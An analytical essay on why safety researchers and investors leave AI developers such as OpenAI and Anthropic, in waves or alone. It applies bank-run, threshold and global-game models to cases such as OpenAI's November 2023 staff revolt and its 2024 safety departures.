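# When safety staff or investors leave AI developers together

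## Who can withdraw from an AI developer, and what counts as leaving together

In November 2023, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board reinstated the chief executive it had just dismissed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). In one week of February 2026, a safety researcher at Anthropic, a research scientist at OpenAI and two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resigned without a joint letter or shared demand, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

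OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all train large general-purpose AI systems, and all depend on people who could withdraw their support. Withdrawal here means resigning, refusing the company further money, or selling one's shares in it. Few employees are safety staff, meaning those whose main work is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the company's AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, told Goldman for *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI and that about 16 remained by August of that year. In groups this small, a small number of resignations can halve a team, and it is hard to tell whether the departures are connected or coincidental.

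### What staff take with them

A person who resigns takes away labour, knowledge and some of the company's reputation, and the size of each loss can differ. Labour is usually the easiest to replace. Knowledge is harder, because safety research feeds into ordinary products. Goldman notes that researchers who set out to control future systems also produced some of the best methods for stopping present ones from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons. When such researchers leave, the company keeps their code but loses their skill, often to a competitor. Jan Leike and John Schulman both moved from OpenAI to safety research at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*, and VKTR reports that Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic in early 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. A wave of resignations from one developer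 therefore need not reduce the amount of safety work in the industry.

A departure can affect a developer's reputation even when the lost labour is trivial. Jacob Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic when he resigned in September 2026 over the danger of human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk in the days after his post, but attributes it partly to chief executives calling for a slowdown. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says he thinks companies fear reputational damage because it makes staff harder to keep and hire, and that this fear is part of why outside pressure has worked. He is arguing for more such pressure, so this is an advocate's reading.

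Many employees are also small shareholders, because developers pay them partly in shares that become theirs over time, or vest. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* relays an Axios interview in which Coxon said that Anthropic employees must stay six months before any shares vest, so he left with none. He kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Employees who leave normally forfeit their unvested shares but may still own part of the company. Vesting also gives them a reason to time their exits, and those who joined together may reach a vesting date together.

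### What investors can refuse

An investor who buys new shares in an AI developer ordinarily has no right to a refund, unlike a bank depositor, who can ask for their money back on any working day. The investor's money belongs to the company, which may already have spent it on chips. In return, the investor holds a claim on future profits and perhaps a vote. An investor who loses faith in the developer can therefore only decline to put in more money or find someone else to buy the shares.

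Private companies raise money in rounds. In each round, the company and its investors agree on what the business is worth before the new money arrives (the pre-money valuation). An investor who puts in *x* in a round that raises *R* at a pre-money valuation of *V* gets a fraction *x* / (*V* + *R*) of the company. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Smaller investors joined later, and the round closed at $122 billion and a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, whose headline is in Singapore dollars. Nvidia's $30 billion therefore bought about 3.5% of the company.

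How much an investor's refusal hurts a company depends on how soon it needs its next funding round. OpenAI's needs are large. When it was raising up to $110 billion, it had just increased its forecast of the cash it would burn by $111 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026). By November 2026 it was reportedly raising another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

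A company also may not have received all the money it announces. Amazon initially committed $15 billion to OpenAI, and another $35 billion depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching artificial general intelligence, The Straits Times reports. An instalment of this kind keeps money out of the company for a while, but it gives the investor limited freedom to withhold it, because the contract fixes the conditions, and these had nothing to do with safety. Amazon had paid the whole $50 billion by August 2026, ahead of a listing expected in 2027, according to Sina's *消息称亚马逊已完成对OpenAI的500亿美元注资* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. Nvidia had earlier pledged up to $100 billion, and Verdict's *OpenAI raises $110bn from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank ahead of IPO* could not establish whether the $30 billion from Nvidia replaced that pledge or added to it. If it replaced the pledge, Nvidia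 reduced its commitment by as much as $70 billion without anyone announcing a withdrawal.

Selling shares works differently, because the buyer pays the seller and the company's cash does not change. A private company's shares have no open market, so staff often have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which employees or early investors can sell to chosen buyers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic was preparing one at a valuation of at least $350 billion, alongside a new funding round. Employees who sell in such an offer usually keep their jobs, and many will want the money for personal reasons, such as buying a house. A sale withdraws money they had at risk in the company, but on its own it is weak evidence that they have lost confidence in it.

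A stock market listing opens the sale to everybody. When Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, the company sold 956.35 million shares and existing holders sold 23.65 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. That raised about $79 billion for Anthropic, before fees, and about $2 billion for the holders. Most insiders had to wait because of a lock-up, a period after the listing when they may not sell. It lasts 180 days for directors, officers and nearly all other holders and 365 days for the co-founders, according to Boston 25 News' *A glossary to help understand what happens in an initial public offering*, but some shares are released earlier, in stages. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives the schedule from the prospectus, under which up to 316 million shares could come onto the market on the first trading day and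 up to about 1.6 billion within 76 days, though nobody has to sell.

Fixed release dates bunch sales together even if sellers ignore one another. Anthropic's employees may sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first results, according to Mint. After that, most must set the number, price and date of their sales in advance, and many must wait 60 days. Employees under such a plan cannot sell in response to colleagues' sales the same day.

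Investors can sometimes vote instead of leaving, though their votes carry less weight than their money would suggest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) assigns 50.1% of the general shareholder vote to a company that the co-founders own, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The business partners who hold most of the Class N shares have no ordinary vote, so most of their formal power lies in refusing to provide money or selling their shares.

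### Four events under one headline

News reports use "exodus" for at least four different things, and what a reader should conclude from each is different.

| What happened | Test | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed joint exit: people promise one another to leave | Did they make the promise before any of them left? | A signed text, a common leaving date, a common next employer |
| Run: each person leaves partly because others are leaving or are expected to | Would the person have stayed if he or she had expected everyone else to stay? | Exits that spread through teams and friendships; leavers who cite other people's exits |
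| Simultaneous exits with a common cause: an event or date moves several people, none of whom influences the others | Would each have left at that time while knowing nothing of the others? | Exits that follow the event and include people who had no contact |
| Dismissals and closed teams | Did the company end the job? | Termination notices, an announced reorganisation |

The same four explanations apply when several funders stay out of a round. They may have agreed to do so, each may have stayed out because it expected the others to, they may have reacted separately to the same bad results, or the company may not have wanted them.

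Dismissals should be easy to separate from withdrawals, but reports of departures still mix the two. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* (May 2024) counts eight safety-minded people who had recently left, but OpenAI had reportedly fired two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. The other six left between February and May, and the company closed its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI more capable than people, only after the team's two leaders had resigned. In October 2026, OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, and they replied that it had punished them for putting safety first, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. Whatever the motive, the three did not withdraw, because the company ended their jobs. Their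 dismissal is still relevant to runs, since a dismissal can frighten or anger the people who remain.

Runs and common causes are much harder to separate. Kokotajlo described the OpenAI departures of 2024 to Goldman as uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up". If he is right, the staff did not agree to leave together. But there could still have been a run, since a researcher who gives up individually may do so partly because half the team has gone. A common cause can also start a run, so that some people in the same wave leave because of the original cause and others because of the earlier departures.

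Departures can cluster by chance, even if the people leaving didn't influence each other and had no shared reason to go. Suppose, using invented figures, that the large developers employ 300 researchers whose resignations would make the news, and that each independently has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year. That gives an average of 45 departures a year, or 0.87 a week. Under a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, the chance of four or more in a given week is about 1.2%, and the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 46%.

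### Threats and letters

A threat to leave is conditional, and if it succeeds nobody has to go, whereas after an actual exit the company must manage without the people who left. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened an agreed joint exit. The threat was comparatively low-risk for them because they wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, as the text in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) shows. Signing also commits people less firmly than resigning does, so the number of signatures is an upper limit on how many would have left, assuming that the non-signers would have stayed.

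A public letter may contain no threat. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three researchers whom OpenAI fired that year published a letter urging the company to keep working with outside evaluators. They had already been fired, so they had no labour to withhold. People who sign a public statement together may also have left at different times. Kokotajlo and his former colleague William Saunders wrote jointly in August 2024 about why they had resigned from OpenAI, but Saunders had resigned in February and Kokotajlo in April.

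### Three views, and where they part

Some people expect each withdrawal to make staying less attractive to those who remain. On this view, each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must leave before they will leave too. A small shock can then push out the few people with low thresholds, and their exits can push out people with higher ones, until a team or funding round collapses even though most of its members would have preferred to keep it.

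Others think that people leave in clusters because they saw the same decision, lost faith in the same managers or reached the same vesting date, and that each would have left even if the others had stayed. A wave of this kind stops once the people affected by the shared cause have left, and it is evidence more about the company than about the leavers' influence on one another.

Some think that too few people leave, because a person who resigns alone bears the whole burden, losing unvested shares and sometimes being bound by a non-disparagement agreement (a contract that forbids criticising the company), while the company carries on. They see this as either a coordination failure, in which everyone would gain by acting together but no one acts because each expects the others not to, or free riding, in which people benefit from something while leaving the burden to others.

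These views can all be true of different people or different years. Where they really conflict, the conflict comes down to four questions.

- Does one exit cause the next? It might do so even without good reason, through an information cascade, a sequence in which people copy earlier choices and disregard what they know themselves. If two people leave because of something they saw and twenty copy them, 22 resignations contain the information of two.
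- Can people bind themselves in advance? The obvious device is a conditional commitment, a promise to act that binds only if enough others make the same promise. It should help people who would gladly go in company. It does less for free riders, who would rather that others signed, unless their own signatures are needed to reach the number.
- Do a few informed funders act differently from a large market? Three companies supplied $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round, about 90%, and they can talk to one another and to the management. Buyers of listed shares face a wider information asymmetry, a situation in which insiders know things about the company that outsiders cannot check.
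- Does withdrawal change what the company does? If it changes nothing, those who want more people to leave have lost their main reason, and if the company fills a worried researcher's post with someone less worried, further departures could make it less careful.

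## The view that withdrawals feed themselves

Bank runs are the best-studied example of withdrawals that feed themselves. Economists can show why sensible depositors sometimes empty a sound bank, and other researchers have applied similar reasoning to riots, strikes and workplaces. This reasoning seems well suited to AI developers, because their safety staff are few, often know one another and notice who leaves.

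### How a sound bank fails

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, modelled a bank that puts its depositors' money into projects that take two periods to pay off. If the bank stops a project after one period, it gets back only what it put in. After that first period, some depositors discover that they need their money at once, while others can wait, and nobody else can tell which are which. The bank insures depositors against needing money early by promising early withdrawers slightly more than they paid in. It can keep that promise as long as only the depositors who need their money early withdraw it then.

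In an invented example, 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank puts the money into a project that turns each $1 into $1.50 if it is finished, and promises $1.20 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 people who need their money withdraw, the bank pays them $30. The other $70 grows to $105, so the 75 who waited get $1.40 each, more than they would have got by withdrawing. If everybody tries to withdraw, the bank owes $120 and has $100. It can pay the first 83 people in full and has almost nothing for the rest. Anyone who waits gets nothing, so it is better to withdraw when everyone else does.

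In general, if a finished project pays *R* and a fraction *f* of depositors withdraw early, having been promised *r* each, then each depositor who waits gets *R*(1 − *rf*)/(1 − *f*), provided the bank's money hasn't run out. With these figures, waiting and withdrawing both pay $1.20 at 50 withdrawals, and beyond that withdrawing is the better choice.

Each outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. The projects are equally good in both, and only the depositors' expectations of one another differ. Diamond and Dybvig accept that almost anything could shift those expectations, so someone investigating a run may find no bad news behind it. Dybvig, who shared a Nobel prize for this work, also made multiple equilibria the theme of his prize lecture (Dybvig 2022).

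Banks have traditionally stopped runs by suspending withdrawals, and governments prevent them by insuring deposits. Insurance works because a depositor who is sure of being paid next month has no reason to queue today.

### From depositors to staff

Employees do not need to rush to leave before their colleagues. A researcher's salary does not depend on resigning first, and early leavers do not use up money that later leavers were counting on. An employee who is unsure can usually wait a month and lose little.

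Partners in a struggling law firm do face something like a queue, because those who leave late can lose money. The Practice's *Why Law Firms Collapse* (2017) reviews 37 collapses of large American firms between 1988 and 2014. Typically, profits had slipped from a peak but the firm was still making money. Then a senior partner with many clients left with a group of colleagues, sometimes for an unrelated reason such as a government job. Other groups followed over the next few months. Because partners are paid a share of the profits, each departure could cut the pay of those who remained. Leavers could also take out the capital they had put in. Howrey, one of the firms, paid departed partners more than $113 million in its last full year, when its revenue was $262 million. Partners who stayed to the end risked having to return months of pay to the firm's creditors.

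Relatively few salaried lawyers and staff at these firms left by choice before the end. The Practice argues that partners would not have run either if they had been ordinary employees, and notes that nearly all the staff of Delta Air Lines and Chrysler stayed through bankruptcy. This is strong evidence against treating AI staff like depositors, since owners and employees faced the same trouble at the same firm and only the owners left in a rush. Pay may not explain the whole difference, though, because the salaried staff probably knew less about the firm's finances, and they had no clients to take to a new employer.

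AI researchers fall somewhere between partners and ordinary employees, because they receive both a salary and shares. If departures lower the company's value, the shares that a researcher has yet to earn are worth less, so the researcher gains less by staying. But shares that have already vested lose value whether or not their owner resigns, and only selling them helps. A fall in the share price therefore gives staff a better reason to sell than to resign.

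Resignations could spread mainly because they leave the remaining staff with more work and fewer allies. Safety teams need allies because they compete with product teams for computing power and for influence over releases. OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team 20% of the company's computing power, according to Transformer, yet Jan Leike said when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had been "struggling for compute". If he and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, both senior figures, could not secure what the company had promised, their junior colleagues had little chance of doing so without them. OpenAI closed the team within days.

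Staying can also hurt a researcher's reputation somewhat. Outsiders cannot see what a safety team achieves internally, and after a well-known colleague resigns in protest, some will take staying as approval of the company. The best researchers may leave first, since they have the best offers elsewhere, which would leave the team weaker than its headcount suggests. The Practice describes a similar pattern among law partners, where the first to leave are often the most underpaid and therefore the most valuable to the firm.

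None of these pressures takes effect within hours, so if staff runs happen at AI developers, they should usually look more like the months of departures at the law firms than a bank run that happens in a morning. That makes them harder to tell from ordinary turnover.

### A team of ten

In the bank model, all depositors who can wait to withdraw are alike, but members of a safety team differ in savings, family obligations and worry about AI. Granovetter (1978) built a model around such differences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's threshold is the point at which the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs, so two people can have the same threshold for different reasons. Granovetter would expect teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it, because they have more to lose.

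Suppose each person in a team of ten resigns once a certain number of colleagues have left. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 resigns first. That departure is enough for the person with threshold 1, two are enough for the next, and this continues until all ten have gone, although nine of them would have stayed if nobody else had left.

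If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and nothing else changes, the first person still resigns, but nobody is willing to leave after only one departure, so the other nine stay. The team's average threshold rises from 4.5 to 4.6, and departures fall from ten to one.

Granovetter writes the process as *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), where *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have acted by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. The process stops when *F*(*r*(*t*)) equals *r*(*t*). In the altered team, it stops after the first tenth leaves, because no one else has a threshold of a tenth or less.

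Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what people want from what the group does. In his example, two crowds of 100 people in a square are almost identical, but newspapers would report a riot by radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other. Similarly, if a whole safety team resigned, that would not prove that most of its members were deeply alarmed, and if only one person resigned, that would not prove that the others were content.

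The altered team can still collapse if someone leaves for an unrelated reason. Suppose the company dismisses its most loyal employee, the person with threshold 9, just after the first resignation. Two people have now gone, so both colleagues with threshold 2 leave. That brings the total to four, the people with thresholds 3 and 4 follow, and soon nobody is left.

Such accidents are common at work, because people also leave for better pay or to follow a spouse. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the group's behaviour less sensitive to the exact thresholds, and so more predictable. Real teams may therefore depend less on their members' exact thresholds than the team of ten does.

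The simple model also leaves out hiring. If the company quickly fills an empty post with someone content to be there, the remaining staff may not count the exit in the same way. A more serious weakness is that nobody can observe the staff's thresholds beforehand. Afterwards, some set of thresholds will always fit the departures that occurred, so the order in which people left cannot show that the model is right.

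### Deciding before anyone has moved

People in Granovetter's model can watch others go first, but staff considering a joint walkout have to guess what their colleagues will do. Suppose each person who leaves loses *c* in pay or shares, and gains a benefit *b* only if at least a fraction *k* of the group leaves. Anyone who stays gets 0.

If everyone knows *b* exactly and it is larger than *c*, there are two equilibria, as at the bank. Either everyone leaves or everyone stays, depending on what they expect the others to do. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that a little uncertainty can leave only one equilibrium, and *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) extended the result to large groups. In a global game, each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of how much is at stake.

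Suppose each person's estimate of *b* equals the true value plus a small random error, and people leave if their estimate is above some cutoff. The marginal person, whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff, needs to know how many colleagues have higher estimates, because those are the ones who will leave. But nobody knows whether their own error is high or low compared with other people's. The marginal person is therefore equally likely to rank anywhere in the group, and should treat the share who will leave as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

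Let the errors be normally distributed with standard deviation σ, let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution, and let *x* be the marginal person's estimate. If the true benefit is *b*, the share of colleagues with estimates above *x* is 1 − Φ((*x* − *b*)/σ). That share is below some number *z* whenever *b* is below *x* − σΦ⁻¹(1 − *z*). If people know nothing about *b* apart from their own estimates, the marginal person regards *b* as normally distributed around *x* with standard deviation σ. The probability of a share below *z* is then Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − *z*)), which equals *z*, so the marginal person regards the share as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This result doesn't depend on σ, so it holds however small the errors are.

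The rest is short. If the share leaving is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that it reaches *k* is 1 − *k*. Leaving is worth (1 − *k*)*b* − *c* on average to the marginal person, and this is positive only if

*b* > *c* / (1 − *k*).

With *c* = 10 and *k* = 0.6, *b* must exceed 25 for anyone to leave. If *b* is between 10 and 25, nobody leaves, even though everyone would gain if everyone left. The same model produces this coordination failure and, when *b* is higher, mass exits. The benefit needed depends heavily on the required share, rising from just over 12.5 at *k* = 0.2 to just over 100 at *k* = 0.9.

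In a small team, each person's own exit counts towards the total. If six of ten must leave, the marginal person needs at least five of the nine others to leave, and every number of others leaving, from zero to nine, is equally likely. The chance of success is therefore one half, and *b* must exceed 20 instead of 25.

The derivation also needs the strong assumption that some cases are so bad that a person would leave whatever the others did. Colleagues who think the case is nearly that bad can then expect some others to leave, people slightly less worried can expect those colleagues to leave, and so on down to the cutoff. In the game as stated, a lone leaver loses *c* however large *b* is, so everyone staying remains an equilibrium at any *b*. The derivation therefore requires an added condition that in a terrible enough case, either conscience would make people resign alone or a single resignation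 would be enough to succeed. A few people's willingness to leave alone thus affects what their colleagues do, even when none of them actually leaves alone.

Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, applies the method to a workplace, the British health service. In his model, hospital staff decide whether to support a colleague who has reported a danger. He makes the same kind of assumption, that some violations are so severe that management must accept the report regardless of who supports it. In his solution, the penalty for backing a report that management rejects is multiplied by *s*/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of colleagues who must support the report for management to accept it. The formula above has the same structure, because *c*/(1 − *k*) equals *c* plus *c* × *k*/(1 − *k*). In the example, 10 of the required 25 covers the cost of leaving, and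 15 compensates for the risk that too few others will leave.

These results are about idealised players, but *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* cites laboratory experiments as strong support for using global games to predict which equilibrium people reach. Laboratory subjects, however, play for small sums and do not have their careers at stake.

The uniform guess also depends on people having mostly private information. Morris and Shin argue that public news has a larger effect than its content warrants, because each listener learns what everyone else has heard. A researcher who resigns with a public post may tell former colleagues nothing new about the company. But they now know that the whole team has read it, and some may conclude that others will leave now. This is not an information cascade, since they are not copying anyone's judgement of the company.

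### When those who stay benefit too

So far, people have received the benefit only if they left. If a mass resignation instead forced the company to delay a dangerous product, employees who stayed would benefit from the added safety as much as those who resigned, and they would keep their jobs.

This turns the problem into free riding. In a large group, one person's exit almost never decides whether the share reaches *k*. Leavers and stayers both get *b* if enough people leave and nothing if too few do, but leavers also lose *c*. Everyone therefore does better by staying, even if *b* is a thousand times *c*. Being sure that others will leave no longer helps, because it gives a person even less reason to join them.

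In a small team, one person might still decide the outcome. Suppose again that six of ten must leave, and that each of the nine others has a one-half chance of leaving. The tenth person's choice matters only if exactly five of the others leave, which happens about 25% of the time. With *c* = 10, the benefit must exceed about 41, roughly twice the 20 needed when only leavers benefit.

Most real benefits go partly to everyone and partly only to those who leave, and in a large group only the second part counts in the formula. Suppose a walkout is worth 100 to each person who joins, but 80 of that also goes to those who stay. The remaining 20 is less than the 25 needed, so nobody leaves, even though the total benefit is ten times the cost. The part that only leavers get might be a job alongside old colleagues or protection from being singled out for revenge.

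Talking helps less when people benefit from each other's actions whether or not they act themselves. Morris and Shin discuss two players who can tell each other what they know before acting. If neither gains from the other's action without also acting, honest announcements can lead them to the outcome that is best for both. If each gains whenever the other acts, each wants to encourage the other even while planning to do nothing, so they are no longer fully honest. A researcher who hears colleagues say that the situation is bad enough to resign over has to consider whether those colleagues intend to resign too.

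The run model therefore works well when each exit makes staying less pleasant, because people can escape that only by leaving. When people leave to make a company more careful, the model works badly, because those who stay benefit too.

### November 2023 at OpenAI, day by day

The most dramatic example at an AI developer is the staff revolt at OpenAI in November 2023, which lasted five days, from a Friday to a Tuesday.

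On Friday 17 November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, learned from Ilya Sutskever on a video call that the board had fired him. This account comes from a book by the journalist Karen Hao, as retold in 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, later testified that he had spent months gathering evidence about Altman, according to Gold and Delouya's *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026). In public the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, according to Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over temporarily. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, quit in protest, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported.

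The dismissal alarmed OpenAI's stockholders, and Altman spent the weekend of 18 November in talks about returning, according to Tech Monitor (2023). The investors could not simply overrule the directors, because a non-profit's board controlled the company.

The talks failed on Sunday 19 November. Text messages from a later court case, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*, show that Altman asked Murati that evening whether the team should send the board a letter. She replied that it would not matter, because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". The board chose Emmett Shear, former head of the video service Twitch, as chief executive. Late that night Altman suggested a petition in which everyone would say they would quit and join him.

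On Monday 20 November, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. At 1:16 am, Murati had asked Nadella to confirm a sentence in the petition saying that Microsoft had assured OpenAI's employees of jobs "with the same compensation". He confirmed it at 7:10. She told him that the organisers were removing the sentence from the public document and would pass it on privately. The published letter still mentioned positions for all employees, as SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* shows, but it left out the words about pay.

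The count of signatures then rose through the day. The earliest figure in the table comes from Murati's texts, and the figure of 505 comes from Tech Monitor. The three figures with clock times come from McKay's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, and their time zone is unclear. The last figure comes from The Irish Times.

| Monday 20 November | Signatures | Share of 770 staff |
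|---|---|---|
| Before publication | nearly 500 | about 65% |
| At publication | 505 | 66% |
| 11:45 am | over 650 | about 84% |
| 2:11 pm | over 700 | about 91% |
| 6:58 pm | over 737 | about 96% |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% |

Investors were still trying to bring Altman back, and Microsoft had signalled it would not object, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Murati warned Nadella that other companies were trying to recruit the technical staff and asked him for a public show of support to keep them together. By the end of the day, neither staff nor investors had changed the board's mind.

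At 9:33 pm on Tuesday 21 November, Murati texted Microsoft's technology chief that the two sides had agreed. Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Only D'Angelo had been a director before.

### How well the models fit

*Morris-Shin and Global Games*, a set of lecture notes by Angeletos (2004), describes a form of global game in which each person either attacks a status quo or leaves it alone, and the status quo survives or collapses. The revolt resembles this game, with the board as the status quo. The formula explains part of what happened, because *c* was unusually low. Signing was quick, and signers would have to leave only if the board refused. Even then, they could get the same pay at Microsoft. If *c* falls from 10 to 1, the benefit needed at *k* = 0.6 falls from 25 to 2.5. Microsoft's assurance made a mass exit more credible by protecting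 anyone who left, unlike deposit insurance, which stops bank runs by protecting those who stay.

The benefit of signing fits this view less well. If the board gave way, Altman would return for signers and non-signers alike, so each employee could have left the signing to others. OpenAI was also preparing a tender offer, which a mass exit would have endangered. That gave employees a strong reason to want the board to yield, but it explains less well why almost all of them signed, because rescuing the sale would have helped every shareholder, whether or not they had signed.

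Perhaps signing took so little effort or risk that people had no reason to free ride. Or perhaps many feared being left behind in an empty company, or being known as one of the few who refused. Such fears grow as more people sign, which would fit the view that withdrawals feed themselves. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's later testimony that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", so at least one senior manager thought that the alternative to a deal was collapse.

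The growing count is consistent with Granovetter's process but is weak evidence for it. About two thirds of the staff had signed before the letter became public. The other 240 or so signatures came later, when each employee could see that most colleagues had already signed. Some of these later signers may have been waiting for that. Others may only have been asleep when the organisers first passed the letter round, and would have signed even if no one else had. Altman had also proposed the petition and senior executives helped to write it, so the revolt did not spread by itself from one angry employee.

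Granovetter's warning about motives fits the episode better than his arithmetic does. Murati was the first to sign the letter, according to Hao's book, although she had complained to the board about Altman's management. She testified that he had sown distrust among executives, but that she had wanted him to stay. Sutskever also signed, within three days of helping to fire Altman, and said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Anyone who saw only their signatures would have taken them for loyal supporters.

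Investors did not withdraw either. They pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft, the most influential of them, offered to employ the entire staff. Altman told Murati that if the plan to win back the company failed, they would still have "the compute and the ip" (computing power and intellectual property). If he was right, the directors risked losing the staff while Microsoft lost very little, which made the staff's threat more frightening than scattered resignations would have been.

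The revolt has serious limits as evidence about safety departures. The board gave way before anyone had to carry out the threat to leave, so the revolt cannot show whether one resignation would have led to the next. It also pushed in the opposite direction from the one that people worried about AI usually have in mind, since the staff successfully used their joint strength against the board, whose job was to supervise the chief executive.

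Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, who were among the employees most concerned about safety, all appear not to have signed the letter, according to Transformer, although Leike did call on the board to resign. Only 23 employees had not signed by the end of Monday, so these four would make up about a sixth of them. All four left OpenAI within six months, three of them by resigning. The 747 colleagues who said they would leave apparently did not persuade any of the four to join them, which suggests that the four's decisions to leave did not depend on how many others were leaving.

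## The view that people who leave together share a cause

Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike may have decided to resign from OpenAI without influencing one another. They had lived through the same boardroom crisis under the same managers, and people who get the same news in the same job often reach similar conclusions at about the same time.

Money, like news, can prompt several people to leave at the same time. Staff may share a vesting date, or a competitor may try to hire a whole team when its specialism becomes valuable. Pay for the best AI researchers has risen so far that Meta reportedly offered some up to $300 million over four years to stay, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). When investors are eager to fund AI start-ups, many researchers have a good reason to found one in the same few months.

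### How often chance produces a cluster

Some clusters need no shared cause, as the earlier example of 300 researchers showed. For a smaller invented group of 200 safety staff, who again each have an independent 15% chance of leaving in a given year, the average is 30 exits a year, or λ = 30/52 ≈ 0.58 a week. The probability of three or more exits in a given week is then

1 − e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2) ≈ 2.1%.

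With 52 weeks in a year, about one such week is expected each year.

Counting exits by calendar week understates how often three people leave "within a week", because a reporter can start the week on any day. With 30 exits a year, the chance that at least two more people leave in the seven days after any one exit is about 11%. That produces three or four such clusters a year on average, though some overlap.

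A weak shared cause makes clusters much more likely. If some event raises each person's chance of leaving that week from about 0.3% to 2%, the expected number of exits rises to four and the probability of three or more rises to about 76%, though nearly everyone still stays. An outsider who saw four people leave at once could not tell from the number alone whether they had influenced one another.

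### OpenAI in 2024

Chance is a poor explanation for the safety staff departures at OpenAI in 2024. By Kokotajlo's count, about 14 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) left in the first eight months of the year. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. At an annual turnover rate of 15%, about three of the 30 would have left in that time, and the probability of 14 or more departures would be below one in a million. Even at 30%, it would be only about one in 600.

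The count comes from one former employee, who left in April and so counted later exits from outside the company. OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record, but gave no figure. Nobody seems to have published another count.

The names that reporters collected suggest that Kokotajlo was roughly right. Transformer had counted eight departures by mid-May, and Goldman had added eight more by late August, including the co-founder John Schulman. The total of 16 is slightly more than Kokotajlo's 14, but the two lists may use a broader definition of safety staff than he did. Transformer also checked a December 2023 post announcing research grants from the Superalignment team. Ten people had contributed to it, not counting administrative and communications staff, and only three of them were still at OpenAI in May. One of those three, Collin Burns, was on Goldman's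 list by August.

Outsiders disagree about whether the exits matter. Goldman notes that many leading researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, consider the fear of AI destroying humanity overhyped. If they are right, the exits are weak evidence of how dangerous OpenAI's work was. But the common-cause explanation requires only that the people who left shared a worry, even if it was unjustified.

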